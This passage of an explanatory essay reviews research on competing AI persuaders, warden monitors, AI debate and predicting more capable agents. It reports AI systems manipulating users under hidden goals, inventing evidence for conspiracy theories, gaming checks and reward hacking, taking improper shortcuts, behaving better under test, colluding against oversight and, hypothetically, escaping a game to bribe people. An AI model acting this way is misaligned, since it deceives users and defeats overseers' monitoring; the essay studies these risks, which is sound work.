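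The researchers then turned to the people who had heard the case for the theory and told them that the AI had misled them. A second copy of the model rebutted the first copy's false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In a repeat with the ordinary version of GPT-4o and 814 people, belief rose by 11.9 points and then fell by 15.4, again ending below the starting level.

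If the effects had added up, an opposing argument with an effect of 12.1 points would have left people in the first study 1.5 points above their starting level. The second AI did better than that, but it spoke last, knew exactly what the first AI had claimed, and had the researchers vouching for it. A rival campaign would have to convince voters on its own that the other side had lied to them. Nobody tested the reverse order, in which an honest AI speaks first and a dishonest one replies. The experiment shows that a second AI can undo a large effect within minutes, but not how often rival campaigns would do so.

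An opponent can also intervene during the persuasion. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) had 120 people make four decisions with an AI assistant's help: whom to hire, which files to open to a coding agent, which business strategy to pitch and which fund to invest in. In two of the four, the assistant had a hidden goal, such as getting the participant to choose the weaker candidate. Some participants also had a "warden", a second AI that read the conversation and sent them private warnings when it detected manipulation. The warden could not block or alter the assistant's messages.

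The assistants with hidden goals succeeded 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one, even though the warden was an older and weaker model than the assistant. The reduction was largest for the investment decision, at 45 percentage points, and smallest for hiring, at 19 points, where it was not statistically significant. In 16,212 simulated conversations with AI systems playing the user, wardens cut the success rate from 34.7% to 12.3%. A weaker opponent can evidently prevent most of a persuader's successes if the opponent sees the whole conversation and the user listens to it.

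The warden also raised false alarms. It made people 8.6 percentage points less likely to take the suitable decision when their assistant was honest. If a wrong decision is equally bad in both cases, a warden is worth having only when more than a certain share *m* of assistants have hidden goals:

*35.0 × m = 8.6 × (1 − m), so m ≈ 0.20*

If only 10 in 1,000 conversations involved a hidden goal, the warden would prevent three or four bad decisions and cause about 85. The figure of 85 somewhat overstates the harm, because people who refused an honest coding agent access to a folder usually offered it the specific files instead. But a warden that monitored every conversation would still have to raise far fewer false alarms or issue warnings only when the stakes were high.

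### When one company controls the channel

A warden works because it can take part in the conversation, which most rivals can't. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) is a good test of what happens when only one side can speak. People chose a book with help from a chatbot instructed to promote sponsored titles, and the sellers of the other books had no chance to reply. Even when the researchers told people about the chatbot's instructions in advance and labelled the sponsored books, 55.5% chose one. When the researchers offered them a dollar instead of the book, they valued their books at least as much as other shoppers did.

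When the chatbot tried to conceal that it was persuading, the share fell to 40.7%. This fits with Velez and colleagues' finding that hidden persuasion has a weak effect. They find the weak effect somewhat reassuring, because a company that wanted more influence would have to persuade openly, which is easier to regulate and more likely to drive customers away. The book experiment is less reassuring, because open promotion lost very little of its effect when people knew about it. People may be less forgiving of a chatbot that promotes a candidate, but nobody has shown how much less.

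An advantage in reach may also grow by itself. The company with the most users sees the most conversations, learns fastest which replies change people's minds, and can use its income to attract more users. Its rivals can copy its model more easily than its audience. The formula suggests an advantage in reach matters more as AI becomes more persuasive, because every persuader's effect rises while the gap in reach stays the same.

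### When models lean the same way or cooperate

Assistants from different companies would do little to cancel each other's influence if they all leaned in the same direction. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) reviews simulations in which language models played politicians, and notes that the models default to progressive positions when nobody assigns them a persona. It also reports that Chen and colleagues compared seven models and found stronger persuasion towards Democratic positions. If that is right, the same model would be more persuasive for a Democratic campaign than for a Republican one.

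The evidence for a difference in persuasive strength is weaker than the evidence for a difference in default opinions. In an August 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, the chatbots argued for the liberal side on immigration and the conservative side on the minimum wage. A larger effect on immigration could therefore come from the issue rather than the political direction of the argument. To separate the two, researchers would have to assign models to argue both sides of each issue. Costello and colleagues did this with conspiracy theories and found roughly equal effects, but that result may not hold for party politics.

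Biases that differ between companies are less of a problem than biases they share. If every company's models favoured their own maker, as Truthful AI found for Claude, people who used different assistants would get different slants, which would partly offset each other. A shared bias can arise without anyone intending it, because the companies train on much the same text and hire similar people to rate the answers.

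Rivals might also cooperate. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* points out that one AI will expose another's lies only if it is motivated and able to. An AI that manages a minister's correspondence may never see what the finance department's AI has claimed. Even AI systems with different goals could share an interest, for instance in weaker oversight of AI, and would then have no reason to contradict each other on that subject.

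Some evidence suggests that software can learn to cooperate against the public without an agreement. Calvano and colleagues (2020) let learning programs set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. The programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level, although they could not communicate. In the AI Security Institute's July 2026 incident, some agents left public messages offering to work with others. Neither case involved two systems agreeing to mislead the same person, so both show only that AI systems won't necessarily act as rivals.

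An operator can also stage a disagreement. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), 480 Japanese participants talked with an AI that encouraged them to take up an activity, while a second AI called Yuu raised objections. Participants tended to go along when Yuu gave in. Hearing both sides, which ought to protect people, then helps the persuader. A voter who hears two AI systems argue therefore needs to know whether the same operator runs both.

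Human rivals have cooperated in this way too. In January 1954, competing American cigarette makers jointly ran an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers that played down the evidence linking smoking to cancer. Their efforts to win smokers from each other partly cancelled out, but they all wanted people to keep smoking. AI companies likewise compete for users, but they all benefit when people trust AI. Costello and colleagues found that trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale when the model argued for the conspiracy theory and by 0.37 when it argued against it. Two opposing persuaders could thus cancel each other's effect on the disputed question while both making people more willing to believe the next AI.

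### Who speaks first and who speaks last

Equally strong persuaders may not cancel each other's influence if they speak at different times. In a 2010 study of opinions on urban growth and the Patriot Act, an American surveillance law, Chong and Druckman found that most people gave more weight to the later of two competing messages when days or weeks separated them. The effect of the earlier message had faded by then. Only people who had thought hard about the earlier message when they heard it tended to stick with it.

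The limited evidence on AI also suggests that the last persuader has the advantage. The second AI in the conspiracy experiment more than reversed the first one's effect. In Anthropic's experiment with data analysts, 60% of those who had already taken the opposite position switched to the one the agent favoured. And because AI's effect on policy opinions fell by about six sevenths within 5 to 10 months, an argument made in spring would have little effect left to counter one made in the week before an election.

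The advantage reverses when persuasion leads to an action that people can't easily undo, such as signing a petition, giving money or voting early. A campaign that asks for an immediate commitment can benefit before its opponent replies.

People can also be warned before either persuader speaks. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports studies in which some participants read a general warning before an AI tried to change their views. In one of the studies, another group also learned that particular AI's motives. The title's claim that such a warning helps is consistent with the 28% reduction DiGiuseppe and Robison found after warning people of partisan bias. A warning costs far less than a counter-campaign and doesn't require winning the argument. A side that cannot match its rival's AI may therefore do better to attack the AI's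 motives than to answer its claims.

### Persuasion as a weapon between governments

The formula treats each side's goal as fixed, but persuaders can also take each other's plans into account. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models mathematically how ruling groups, or "elites", would shape public opinion if AI made it cheap to change. These elites are operators in the sense used here, since the goals are their own. An elite needs the support of at least half the public to carry out a policy, and it can pay to shift that support, with larger shifts costing disproportionately more. Its preferred policy may change from year to year.

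Suppose that 65% of people support a tax cut. The government wants it too, but there is an even chance that it will want the opposite next year. Getting its way is worth 1 unit each year to the government, and shifting support by *x* percentage points costs *x*² ÷ 400. A 20-point shift therefore costs 1 unit, as much as the government gains from getting its way for a year.

If the government does nothing now, it has a 50% chance of having to move opinion by 15 points next year at a cost of 0.56, so its expected cost is 0.28. Lowering support to 60% now costs 0.06 and leaves a 50% chance of a further 0.25 later, for an expected total of 0.19. The government saves by shrinking a majority that agrees with it, because an evenly divided public is easier to move to either side. Kunievsky proves that a single elite in this model never moves opinion away from an even split, and that it approaches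 the split faster as persuasion gets cheaper.

The result changes if a rival takes power next year and always wants the opposite of what the first government would want. If support stays at 65%, the rival can overturn the majority for 0.56 whenever it wants, so the first government can expect no benefit from next year's policy. If the first government raises support to 70%, overturning the majority would cost the rival one unit, which is all it would gain. The majority then survives, and there is an even chance that it suits the first government next year. That chance is worth 0.5 to the first government, and raising support costs it only 0.06. The government therefore pushes opinion away from the middle, whereas without a rival it would push opinion towards the middle from the same starting point.

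Kunievsky calls a majority like this a "semi-lock". In this model, competition can preserve a broad consensus, but only while large majorities are expensive to overturn. If persuasion became four times cheaper, the rival could afford to shift 40 points, so the first government would have to raise support to 90%, which would cost 0.39 and still be worthwhile. If it became nine times cheaper, the rival could overturn even unanimous support, and the first government would leave opinion at 65%. In a longer version of the model, which Kunievsky solved numerically, very cheap persuasion brings opinion back to an even split even with two elites.

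The model helps explain why rivals might not simply cancel each other's influence, but its assumptions are strong. It assumes that opinion stays where an elite puts it until someone pays to move it, whereas in the experiments opinion mostly drifted back within months. If opinion drifts back, an elite gains less from shifting it a year in advance. The model also assumes that the elites take turns, so the public never hears both at once, and that persuasion costs both the same. "Polarisation" in the model means only that the public is close to evenly split, as it could be over a tax that nobody feels strongly about.

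### What an average of zero can hide

Suppose that half the population rate a policy at 70 and half at 30, so that the average is 50. Each side has an AI that moves people by 4 points. The average stays at 50 in both of the following cases:

| Who hears what | Supporters | Opponents | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any persuasion | 70 | 30 | 40 |
| Everyone hears only their own side's AI | 74 | 26 | 48 |
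| Everyone hears only the other side's AI | 66 | 34 | 32 |

The outcome in the middle row is a real possibility because people can choose an assistant that shares their politics. Smithsonian Magazine reports that American voters who talked with a model that argued for the candidate they already preferred became more attached to that candidate. If such shifts on opposing sides canceled out, a researcher who looked only at the national average would miss them.

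*Supporting Perspective Acquisition and Opinion Formation on Societal Issues* (2026), a small Japanese study, found that people's opinions moved in both directions after they watched AI systems argue. Six people watched AI-generated debates, performed as rap battles, on each of 20 topics. They changed their stance in 63 of 120 cases, mostly by small steps. In 11 cases they moved from neutral to disagreement and in 7 from neutral to agreement, a net shift of only 4 toward disagreement. The study had no comparison group, and some people would have answered differently the second time anyway.

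Feelings about other people may also change while opinions on an issue stay the same. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), American partisans discussed an issue they cared about with a GPT-4.1 chatbot, which took on a party identity and a position. The researchers measured participants' warmth towards each party separately from their agreement with their own initial position. As the title indicates, conversations that went against what people expected of a party reduced polarisation. An operator who wanted to increase hostility could presumably try conversations that confirm those expectations, and a survey limited to policy questions could miss the effect.

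The other hidden effect is on trust. *Powerful misaligned AIs* lists several ways people might react to seeing two AI systems contradict each other. They might set up a procedure for resolving disagreements, trust one system far more than the other, distrust both, or dismiss the contradiction as an ordinary mistake. A procedure can help, at least on factual questions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges' accuracy on claims about COVID-19 rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after they heard two AI systems debate. But if people who check everything fall behind, as *Powerful misaligned AIs* argues, many will feel pressure to pick one system and stop checking it against its rivals, whose arguments will then no longer reach them.

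## Whether arguments between AI systems favour the truth

When two AI persuaders cancel each other's influence, average opinion stays where it was. But if the side with the truth usually won, people who heard both sides would end up with more accurate beliefs. Courts and defenders of a free press have long relied on this idea, and AI researchers have tried to use it to supervise AI. Experiments suggest that the truth has an advantage when listeners can check some of what they hear. When they can't, a capable AI can make a false case about as persuasive as a true one.

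### What rivals reveal to a judge

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) studies a decision-maker who depends on informants with a stake in the decision. The informants can withhold facts but can't lie, because the decision-maker can verify whatever they say. A shrewd decision-maker may then need only one informant. Suppose a landlord can show a tenant a flat's energy rating, from A to G. A landlord with an A will show it. Tenants who know this will assume that a silent landlord has a B at best, so landlords with a B will show theirs too. The same reasoning applies to each lower rating, until only a landlord with a G has nothing to gain by showing it.

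A tenant can't draw a conclusion from a landlord's silence about energy ratings if the tenant has never heard of them or doesn't wonder why the landlord is silent. Milgrom and Roberts found that adding more informants does not generally solve this problem, but that informants with sufficiently opposed interests can. Each side then has a reason to reveal what the other wants to hide, so the listener needs less skill. The result holds only if listeners can verify the claims and hear both sides.

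A simple example shows what happens without verification. Two dealers each have a used car for sale. Each car has a 50% chance of a hidden fault, and both dealers know the condition of both cars. If they can show the buyer inspection reports, each will expose any fault in the other's car, so the buyer will get a sound car whenever there is one, which is 75% of the time. If they can only talk, each will call their own car sound and the other's faulty, whatever the truth. The buyer then hears the same two speeches in every case, so however eloquent the dealers are, the buyer learns nothing and gets a sound car only 50% of the time.

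Even verifiable facts may stay hidden if each side can reveal only its own. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) describes two companies that each sell a drug with a 20% chance of working well for any given patient. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy only if the better drug has more than a 50% chance of working well for them. Each company can either publish data showing every patient how well its own drug will work for them, or publish nothing. The table shows the share of patients who buy from each company.

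| | B publishes nothing | B publishes |
|---|---|---|
| A publishes nothing | A 25%, B 25% | A 40%, B 20% |
| A publishes | A 20%, B 40% | A 34%, B 34% |

Company A sells more if it publishes no data about its own drug, whatever company B does, and the same is true for B. So neither publishes and patients learn nothing, although both companies would sell more if both published. If each company could also publish data about its rival's drug, each would want to, and patients could learn everything.

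Gentzkow and Kamenica prove a general version of this. Competition never leaves people less informed than collusion would, provided that each side alone could supply any information that all the sides could supply together. Their model also assumes that nobody can drown out a rival's evidence with useless messages. That assumption is less safe with AI, which can write far more than anyone will read.

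Other work is more encouraging about competition. In a laboratory experiment, Wu and Ye (2021) found that two competing informants revealed more in total than one did. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) analyses sellers who can each reveal only the quality of their own offer, and finds that each reveals more as the number of rivals grows.

People may not need to hear both sides. In the model in *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020), a listener chooses a single informant after all the informants have committed to a way of reporting. If the informants are even slightly unsure of each other's aims, the listener gets the full benefit of the information. This is reassuring about people who use a single AI assistant only if they choose the most informative one, and users have tended to reward assistants that flatter them.

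### AI debate and its central claim

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed using rivalry to supervise AI systems that know more than the people judging them. The procedure, known as AI debate, has four steps:

1. Two equally capable AI systems receive a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, including objections to what the other has said.
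3. A judge, who may know much less than either of them, reads the exchange and picks a winner.
4. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense, and the process repeats with new questions.

The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, training should push both systems towards honesty, including one that would otherwise learn to mislead its supervisors.

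In one of the paper's examples, two AIs debate where someone should go on holiday. The first proposes Alaska and the second proposes Bali, which is warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need a full list of pros and cons, because each debater has a reason to raise the objection most likely to change the verdict.

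Debate can also settle questions that would take the judge far too long to answer alone. Suppose one AI says there are 78,498 prime numbers below a million and another disagrees. The first must say how many are in each half of the range. If its total is wrong, at least one of these two counts must also be wrong, so its opponent picks that half and makes it divide the range again. After about 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can test. Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect debaters, this kind of procedure can answer a very large class of questions even though the judge can make only quick checks.

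The procedure works because the dispute ends at something the judge can check. Irving and colleagues note that two AI systems cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever shows the coin. Their procedure also requires debaters of about equal strength, since a much stronger one might tell lies that the other could not refute. Letting a model debate a copy of itself would meet this requirement.

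Long arguments are harder to check. Researchers who tried the procedure with human debaters found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate, according to BlueDot Narrated's *Debate Update*. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false without knowing which step is to blame. If it challenges ten steps at random, it has a 1% chance of hitting the error. Otherwise, the judge sees that all ten steps are sound and may reasonably conclude that the whole argument is too.

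The researchers had no solution at the time. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) addressed the related problem that the honest debater might need an impossibly long calculation to win. In its versions of the procedure, the honest debater can win with a manageable amount of work even if its opponent does vastly more. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 procedure designed to reduce the problem of hidden errors as well. These results are theorems about idealised debaters, so they don't show how often trained models would find the error.

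A debater can also manipulate a judge who reaches the correct verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) points out that a debater usually has many accurate ways to win and can choose the one that also serves another purpose. For example, an AI arguing correctly that a transport bill would waste money could take all its examples from one minister's past failures. The judge would be right about the bill but would also think less of the minister. In the paper's mathematical model, a debater can shade each statement by an amount too small to affect the verdict, and what it conveys this way can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The paper suggests checking for small errors that persist across rounds, which limits this particular strategy but gives the judge more work.

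### How accurate judges are with and without debate

The 2018 paper included a small test in which the judge was a program that recognised handwritten digits from six pixels. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9% when an honest AI and a lying one took turns choosing them. The liar had to name its false digit in advance. When it could change its answer during the debate, accuracy fell to 74.4%.

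Early attempts with written arguments were less successful. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports that debates of one or two turns had not significantly improved judges' answers to questions about long texts. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got much better results on the same kind of question. Their debaters could read a science fiction story that the judges could not. Human judges chose the right one of two answers 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and answers.

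In these debates, more persuasive models made judges more accurate, because persuasive skill helped the debater with the right answer more than its opponent. When a single AI adviser argued for an answer chosen at random, greater persuasiveness made judges less accurate. This contrast is the best evidence that competition can make persuasive skill favour the truth. But the debaters could quote the story, and software marked every quotation that appeared in it, so the judges could check the most important evidence. People who hear two campaigns argue about immigration usually can't do that.

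*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested debate on claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people already had opinions. Debate made the human judges more accurate, but talking to a single AI adviser made them slightly less accurate. The adviser argued for the truth half the time. It persuaded 74.7% of the judges who had started out wrong when it argued for the truth, and 50.7% of those who had started out right when it argued for a falsehood. Truth therefore had an advantage even when no opponent challenged the adviser.

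The 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues are closer to the situation debate is meant for, because the debaters received neither a source text nor the correct answers. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about unfamiliar topics in science and technology. The judges were either AI models, most of them weaker than the debaters, or people without relevant expertise. The table compares the percentage of correct answers in these three studies. For Khan and colleagues, "before" refers to judges who saw only the question and the two answers.

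| Judges | Before → after debate | Before → after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| People, unseen story (2024) | 60 → 88 | 60 → 78 |
| AI models, unseen story (2024) | 48 → 76 | 48 → 54 |
| People, COVID-19 claims (2025) | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |
| People, unfamiliar science (2026) | 41.3 → 57.6 | 51.3 → 48.8 |
| GPT-5.2, unfamiliar science (2026) | 84.9 → 90.4 | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4, unfamiliar science (2026) | 85.3 → 79.0 | 84.4 → 76.6 |
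| Gemma-3-4B, unfamiliar science (2026) | 72.3 → 47.5 | not tested |

The people in 2026 gained 16 points but ended only a little above the 50% expected from tossing a coin. They had also started ten points lower than the people who talked to a single adviser, which gave them more room to improve. The final scores of these two sets of people differ by nine points. Judges did better as a group than individually. Accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% when Carro and colleagues combined the judges' answers in a vote that gave more weight to confident judges. Letting groups discuss the debate before answering a second time added nothing.

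Debate helped some AI judges and hurt others. Claude Sonnet 4's decline after debate could be due to chance, but Gemma's is too large for that. A judge that already knows most of the answers has little to gain from a debate, and it will always hear a well-argued case for a wrong answer. AI judges on a panel could also persuade each other to give up right answers. In panels of seven copies of the same model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed different models, they gave up a right answer less often (11.1%) than a wrong one (27.8%).

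The comparison with a single adviser probably makes debate look better than it is. *Confirmation bias* (2025) mentions criticism of this benchmark. One obvious problem is that an adviser free to choose its answer would probably be right more than half the time. The comparison makes more sense as a model of an adviser with a hidden goal, whose users can't tell which of its claims serve that goal.

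Debate may matter more for training models than for informing people. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studies models trained on an AI judge's verdicts. Such models can engage in *reward hacking*, which means learning to earn good verdicts without giving good answers. Extra rounds of debate helped most when the judge was weak. Training with a weakened judge that also received the first debater's rebuttal produced nearly as much accuracy as training with a stronger judge that did not.

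Debate does not remove the problem of supervising an AI much more capable than its supervisor. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four ways to supervise a stronger AI. Debate succeeded most often for a given gap in ability, but all four methods succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

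Most persuasion has no judge, rules or opponent. Costello and colleagues tested whether truth has an advantage under those conditions. Their paper, which has also appeared as *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. In each, an AI argued for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about, with an initial belief between 25 and 75 out of 100. The conversations typically lasted five to ten minutes.

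The table shows the average change in belief, in points, when the researchers allowed the models to invent evidence.

| Model | Told to promote the theory | Told to debunk it | False claims when promoting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |

Costello and colleagues conclude that truth had no consistent advantage in these averages. Claude was more persuasive when promoting a theory and Gemini when debunking one, though debunking produced more of the very large changes in belief. The lack of a control group could not explain why belief moved in opposite directions. A more important limitation is that the participants were already unsure and had room to move either way, so the result may not hold for firm sceptics or firm believers.

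When told to promote a theory, GPT-5.2 argued against it in 62.5% of conversations and refused outright in 15.6%. Belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points on average, and only 3.6% of the model's claims were false. OpenAI had evidently built a leading model that resists this kind of instruction, while the other three companies' models mostly complied.

In the third experiment, the researchers explicitly instructed an ordinary version of GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it failed, often because it ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts. When it did argue for the theory, it had 64% of the effect that the same model had without the instruction. Its debunking was as effective as before.

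The remaining 64% suggests that fact-checking has limits. A model can mislead people by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out the context, which is called *paltering*. For example, if an official deleted some emails in the week of an accident, a statement saying so would pass any fact-check, even if the official deleted emails every week. An operator can therefore obey a rule against false statements and still promote a false conclusion, though less effectively.

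#### What people would share

Debunking a theory had a clearly larger effect than promoting it on what people were willing to say in public. In the fourth experiment, 1,272 participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. Debunking reduced the share who would probably post in favour of the theory by 23.9 percentage points and raised the share who would probably post against it by 22.2 points. When the AI promoted the theory, the share who would post in favour rose by 8.8 points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and 4.1 with Gemini, but none of these increases was statistically significant.

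Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful in public about claims that might be false. The difference was just as large among people whose beliefs had not moved in the AI's direction. If real posts follow the same pattern, false beliefs will spread less from person to person than true ones, and an AI that debunks theories may have an advantage over one that promotes them. But nobody published these posts. The pattern also offers little protection in an election, where people can act on a false belief in private.

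### Where truth has an edge

Checking both sides of an argument also favours the true one, even if the two cases were equally persuasive at first. In the fourth of these experiments, GPT-4o reviewed each conversation and rebutted any false claims, whichever side the first AI had taken. Although GPT-4o was much older than the models it was correcting, its corrections reversed the effect of promoting a theory, while the effect of debunking one remained after the same review.

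A correction has to reach people, though. If only some of the people who heard the false case in the first experiment had also received the correction, which lowered belief by 19.2 points, the average change would have been

*13.6 − (19.2 × share who get the correction)*

The net change in belief is zero when about 71% of people receive the correction. If a fact-checker had to text people and only 1.7% replied, as in the campaign that Tadepalli cites, belief would still be 13.3 points above where it started. An assistant that people already use could deliver a correction far more easily, but only if its owner wanted it to.

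Requiring models to be accurate can protect people without having to reach them afterwards. GPT-5.2 shows that a company can do this without weakening its model, and the third experiment suggests that it does not disadvantage honest persuaders. The protection is strongest against an operator who has to use such a model. An operator who is free to choose can use one of the models that complied, or run a downloadable model with its safeguards removed.

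Nobody can check some claims in time, such as a forecast about next year or an account of a private conversation. Other claims are partly about values. Two AI systems could settle what studies of the minimum wage have found, but not how much a higher wage for some workers is worth if others lose their jobs. On such questions, neither side has the advantage that Khan's debaters got from a verified quotation, and the outcome depends more on which side is more persuasive and which reaches more people. A misaligned AI that could choose what to lie about would do best to choose claims like these, such as claims about its own intentions or what a colleague said when nobody else was there.

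## What humans can and cannot predict about a more capable agent

To guard against an AI that picks lies nobody can check, people need some idea of what it will try. The old argument that people can't predict what a much more capable AI will do is largely right about exact actions. But people can often forecast how a contest will end without understanding the moves, and they can measure how a system tends to behave.

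### Vinge's wall and Yampolskiy's proof

The argument began when the mathematician and science fiction author Vernor Vinge tried to write a story about a human with artificially amplified intelligence. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article from Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, quotes the start of his editor's rejection letter: "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can describe a character who runs faster than any real person, but has to think of a smarter character's ideas before writing them down.

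Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, extended this limit on prediction to the course of history. He argued that writers who tried to extrapolate from technology were running into "an opaque wall across the future", because entities more intelligent than people would soon be driving events. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. In 1995, he called everything beyond that point "completely unknowable", according to Elon University's collection of old predictions about technology.

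The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, tried to turn the idea into a proof:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. The person is therefore as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

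Even if nobody can predict every decision a more capable agent makes, someone might still predict 999 out of 1,000. Yampolskiy accepts that people can do better than chance. He claims that they can't predict the agent's decisions precisely and consistently, but his proof doesn't quantify how far short of that they will fall.

It is also doubtful that someone must be as smart as an agent to predict what it will do. A patient with a broken arm can predict that the doctor will order an X-ray while knowing less medicine than the doctor. A poor chess player can predict a chess program's moves by running a second copy of it, at least if the program has no random element. AI developers can run copies of their own models too, but language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a copy shows only which replies are likely.

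### Knowing who will win

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a more careful version of the argument in *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008). He imagines playing chess against the former world champion Garry Kasparov. Yudkowsky, who plays about two games a year, can't predict all of Kasparov's moves, because if he could, he would be at least as good a player. He can still guess that Kasparov will not allow a checkmate on the next move, and that Kasparov will win.

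The Elo system, which rates chess players by their past results, puts a number on the second guess. A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half, and the stronger player's expected score is

*expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−rating gap ÷ 400))*

In the Elo rating system, a player rated 800 points above an opponent has an expected score of 1 ÷ (1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. The weaker player can therefore be almost certain of losing without being able to predict the stronger player's next move. An observer who guessed each move correctly 90% of the time would have only about a 1.5% chance of getting all 40 moves of a game right, if the guesses were independent.

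People who barely know the rules of chess can confidently predict that a top chess program will beat the best human player, because they can rely on the record of earlier games. Cardiff University's *Leave it to the Machines?* notes that by 2023 the world's strongest player, Magnus Carlsen, had no practical chance against Stockfish, a free program that runs on a phone.

Yudkowsky uses a thought experiment to separate this from ordinary ignorance. He imagines assigning a probability to each move Kasparov might make in every position, then having a computer pick moves at random with those probabilities. He would make the same predictions about Kasparov's next move and the computer's, but he would easily beat the computer. A move he thought very unlikely is probably a blunder if the computer plays it, but if Kasparov plays it, Kasparov has probably seen something Yudkowsky missed. *Vingean uncertainty*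 is named for this state of mind, in which people become less sure of an agent's actions as it gets more capable, but surer of where those actions will lead. The article argues that people can still know some things about a smarter mind.

Predicting what a more capable agent will achieve depends on knowing what it is trying to do. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky describes riding to the airport through an unfamiliar city while a friend drives. He can't predict any of the turns, but he is confident of arriving because his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well and knows the roads. If the friend secretly wanted him to miss the flight, the same skill would make Yudkowsky less likely to arrive.

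An AI system's goal is often uncertain. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recalls "Move 37", which AlphaGo played against centuries of conventional wisdom about Go. The paper points out that the kind of training that finds such moves also finds ways to satisfy the wording of a goal while defeating its purpose. A developer who trains a chatbot for high user ratings can predict high ratings without knowing whether the chatbot will earn them with good advice or with flattery.

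### Measuring tendencies

Between the single move and the final result lies a third thing to predict, which is how a system usually behaves.

| What people want to predict | Example in chess | Example in persuasion | What the forecast requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exact action | The next move | What an AI will tell a minister tomorrow | A copy of the system and the same inputs |
| A result | Who will win | Whether the minister will agree | The system's goal and its record in similar contests |
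| A tendency | How often a player sacrifices a piece | How often an AI makes false claims | Many observations under similar conditions |

An agent's tendencies can be predictable even when its individual actions are not. Yampolskiy cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that some physical processes are predictable in broad outline although nobody can learn their details without running them in full.

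AI researchers measure a system's tendencies by running it many times and counting how often it behaves in a certain way. *CheatBench* (2026) tests how often agents exploit flaws in a task instead of doing it properly. In some of its tasks, an agent has an hour to win a game of chess or Go from a favourable position against a very strong program. The agent can make moves and reset the game, but it can also access files and send requests to other software. Testers can count how often an agent tries a trick without having to guess beforehand which one it will try.

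These rates apply only under similar conditions. In the workplace tests by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, models took an improper shortcut in about 2% of runs when the official procedure worked and in about 18% when it was blocked. Someone who had tested only with a working procedure would have underestimated the rate under a blocked one by a factor of about nine.

Rare behaviour is hard to measure. A model that misleads people in 0.3% of conversations has about a 5% chance of misleading no one in 1,000 test conversations. Finding no cases in a test of that size therefore can't rule out a rate of 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 cases in a million real conversations. The estimate is even less reliable if the model behaves better when it detects a test.

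### Limits that bind any agent

People can sometimes predict what an agent will fail to do, however clever it is. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent uncontainable in a domain if people can't hold all of its possible strategies in their minds. A strong chess program is uncontainable to a novice within the game but easily containable in the wider world, where the novice knows it won't knock the board over.

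Even a perfect player of noughts and crosses can't surprise a person who knows the basic strategy, because there is nothing left to discover in the game. This holds only if the player can do nothing except make moves on the grid. *Cognitive uncontainability* describes a hypothetical program that turns its circuits into a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent. Another Arbital article, *Real is rich*, lists less exotic ways to win a real game of chess, such as annoying the opponent, bribing the referee or switching pieces when nobody is looking.

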